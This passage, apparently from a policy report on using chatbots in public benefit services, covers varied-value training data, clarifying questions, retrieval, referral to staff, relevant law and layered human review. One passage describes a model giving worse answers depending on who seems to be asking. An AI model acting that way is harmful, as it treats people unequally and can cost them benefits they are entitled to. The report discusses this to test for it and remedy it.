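Better voting methods also can't help if raters never see the answer they would prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, the votes can't show that some people wanted a religious one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and tested 21 models on the same everyday requests. In English, the range of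 values in the models' replies covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When the researchers drew four replies at random, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. When they asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree.

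In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned on such varied replies beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time at expressing a chosen set of values, while models tuned on ordinary replies did little better than chance. This result supports the method of generating replies more than the dataset. The experiment used prompts from PRISM, and GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. It did not show that anyone received better public services.

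In both projects, researchers decided which groups to consider. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups at two, and the Community Alignment team chose five countries with widely spoken languages and focused on value differences already known from international surveys. Neither approach would find carers who can't trace a child's father, because they would vote like everyone else on most prompts. An agency should therefore publish the groups and exceptions it tests, and let advisers and the people affected add to the list.

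### When the model assumes a fact

A model that lacks a fact should ask for it. The drawback is that everyone has to answer a question that matters to only a few. If a benefit has ten exceptions that each affect 1% of people, asking ten separate questions would drive some applicants away. The model could instead list all ten circumstances in one question and ask whether any applies. When the list is too long or the wording too technical, the model can state the general rule and link to the exceptions.

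Trials with real users show why people's conversations with a model need testing as well as the model itself. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or any other source they liked. When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the comparison group. Participants often left out relevant details, but some also failed to act on good suggestions, so better questions would close only part of the gap.

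Training can make models better at asking questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the likely outcome of the whole conversation instead of its next reply. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. The results are encouraging, but the users were writing documents, and someone can be satisfied with wrong advice about a benefit.

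Where the model doesn't know the rule, giving it the official text is the more direct remedy. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research products that look up documents before answering. They made fewer false or unsupported statements than GPT-4 did alone, but still made them in 17 to 33% of their answers. Newer systems may do better. Looking up the rule can't supply a missing fact about the person. The system may also retrieve the general rule without the exception, so an agency should check that the retrieved passage contains both.

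Some cases should go to a person. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a benefit, 100 of them fall under an exception, and the model would get all 100 wrong. If the system refers 80 of those and 90 of the others to staff, staff will handle 170 cases and can prevent up to 80 errors. The 20 exceptions it misses will still get wrong answers, so the agency also has to check a sample of the cases that stay with the model. A referral helps only if staff reply in time for the person to claim the benefit.

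If the model can answer correctly but gives a worse answer because of who seems to be asking, none of these measures deals with the cause. The agency should remove details such as education or nationality from the prompt when the rule doesn't depend on them. It should keep the person's wish for plain language as a separate style instruction.

### Local data, local models and interpreters

For small languages, more local text is the best-supported remedy for missing knowledge, as the Basque results showed. Public bodies could supply such text from their leaflets, decisions and translated forms, though they need permission to use it and must remove personal information. A list of approved terms, like Singapore's, costs much less and may be enough when only names and titles are wrong.

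A local model gives an agency more control over updates and private records, but someone has to maintain it. On local questions, the large Basque model only roughly matched the leading commercial models of 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Before paying for its own model, an agency should compare it with a current general model given the same local documents. If the general model does as well, the money may be better spent on documents and testers.

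Human interpreters remain the better choice when a mistake could leave someone without a home or medical treatment, or when the person needs to explain a complicated history. They can notice confusion and ask about it, but they are scarce in many languages. An agency can use machine translation for opening hours and appointment reminders, and save interpreters' time for interviews, refusals and appeals. A qualified translator can check a machine draft of a written decision, which is usually quicker than translating it from scratch.

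### What the law requires

In Britain, the Equality Act's duty of due regard applies to public authorities whether they use software or staff. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it never properly checked its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its duty. An agency that buys a chatbot should therefore run its own tests or commission independent ones. The Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which may mean offering a telephone line or a meeting to someone who cannot use the chatbot.

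In the United States, Executive Order 14224 made English the official language in March 2025. It revoked a 2000 order that had required federal agencies to plan for people with limited English, but it does not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still forbids organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied Title VI to a school system that gave many Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. But federal enforcement has weakened. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules against practices that discriminate in effect but not by intent. A poor chatbot is most likely to cause this kind of harm. State laws, such as New Jersey's on translation and interpreting, can require more.

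The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. Its rules for such systems include human oversight and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. An amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). A chatbot that only gives general information may not count as high-risk.

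European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the organisation receiving the score relies heavily on it. The restriction may therefore still apply if a public service adds an official who approves whatever the model recommends.

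Canada's Official Languages Act goes further than a general ban on discrimination. Federal offices that must serve people in both English and French must also tell the public so, a duty known as active offer. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), the Supreme Court held that equal service can require different content for the two language communities. A French chatbot that merely translated the English one could therefore fail to provide equal service if French speakers needed different information. The Act gives no similar right to speakers of other languages, such as Yoruba.

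### When several agencies fail the same person

A second model, random checks and human review each catch different mistakes. In the earlier example, a model wrongly refused 100 of 1,000 eligible people and correctly refused 950 of 1,000 ineligible ones. Suppose a second model would also refuse 40 of those 100 people and accept 48 of the 950. Suppose also that staff recognise 90% of eligible claims and never accept an ineligible one.

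| What the agency does with the 1,050 refusals | Cases staff read | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Lets the second model overturn them | 0 | 40 |
| Has staff read a random fifth | 210 | 82 |
| Has staff read those the second model would accept | 108 | 46 |
| Has staff read those and a random fifth of the rest | 296 | 39 |
| Has staff read all of them | 1,050 | 10 |

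Letting the second model overturn refusals would also lead to 48 wrongful payments. Using it only to choose which cases staff read avoids these payments and, with about half the reading, finds three times as many mistakes as a random check. But staff would never see the cases of the 40 people both models refuse. Reading a random sample of the remaining refusals helps only a few of these people directly, but it lets the agency estimate how many there are and see what their cases have in common.

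Making decisions about entitlements at random would breach equal treatment, so random variation suits only lotteries between equal claims. The agency should run those lotteries with a proper random number generator rather than a language model. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a coin, it answered "heads" 85% of the time.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that human reviewers follow a model's mistakes. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Benefits staff may react differently, but the results are a strong reason to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's.

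The reviewer should also be able to correct the record that led to the mistake. If several agencies rely on the same wrong entry about a child's father, a successful appeal to one of them will not help the carer with the others. If the carer consents, the agency that finds the error should send the correction to the other agencies.

### Failures, tests and remedies

| Failure | Test | Remedy | Sign of success |
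|---|---|---|---|
| An open question gets the same answer every time | Compare repeated answers with those of a suitable group of people | Ask for a list of views, or fine-tune on enough local answers | The answers cover the human range, including rare views, in realistic proportions |
| Pooled votes hide a group's preferences | Measure the reward model's accuracy for each group | Show raters more varied replies and train separate reward models | The group prefers the new answers, and other groups lose little |
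| The model assumes a fact | Ask the question with the fact missing, then with it stated | Ask for the fact, state each possibility, or refer the case to staff | Exceptions are right as often as standard cases, and near misses stay right |
| The model does not know the rule | Add the full official page | Look up current official text that includes the exceptions | Answers to new and rare rules become correct without supplying the page by hand |
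| The answer changes with the person's apparent status | Change only details that the rule ignores | Remove those details from the prompt | Accuracy and refusals are the same for every description |
| A small language gets worse answers | Have a person translate the question into English and ask again | Add local text or better translation, with interpreters for serious cases | Errors on standard and exception cases fall in that language |
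| A summary omits a rare need | List the points in the source and count which ones survive | Summarise contributions separately and have staff read those outside the main themes | Rare points that could change the decision appear in the summary |
| Several agencies fail the same person | Submit the same invented residents to every agency | Have staff review disagreements and a random sample without seeing the model's answer | Fewer people have repeated failures, and the total number of errors does not rise |
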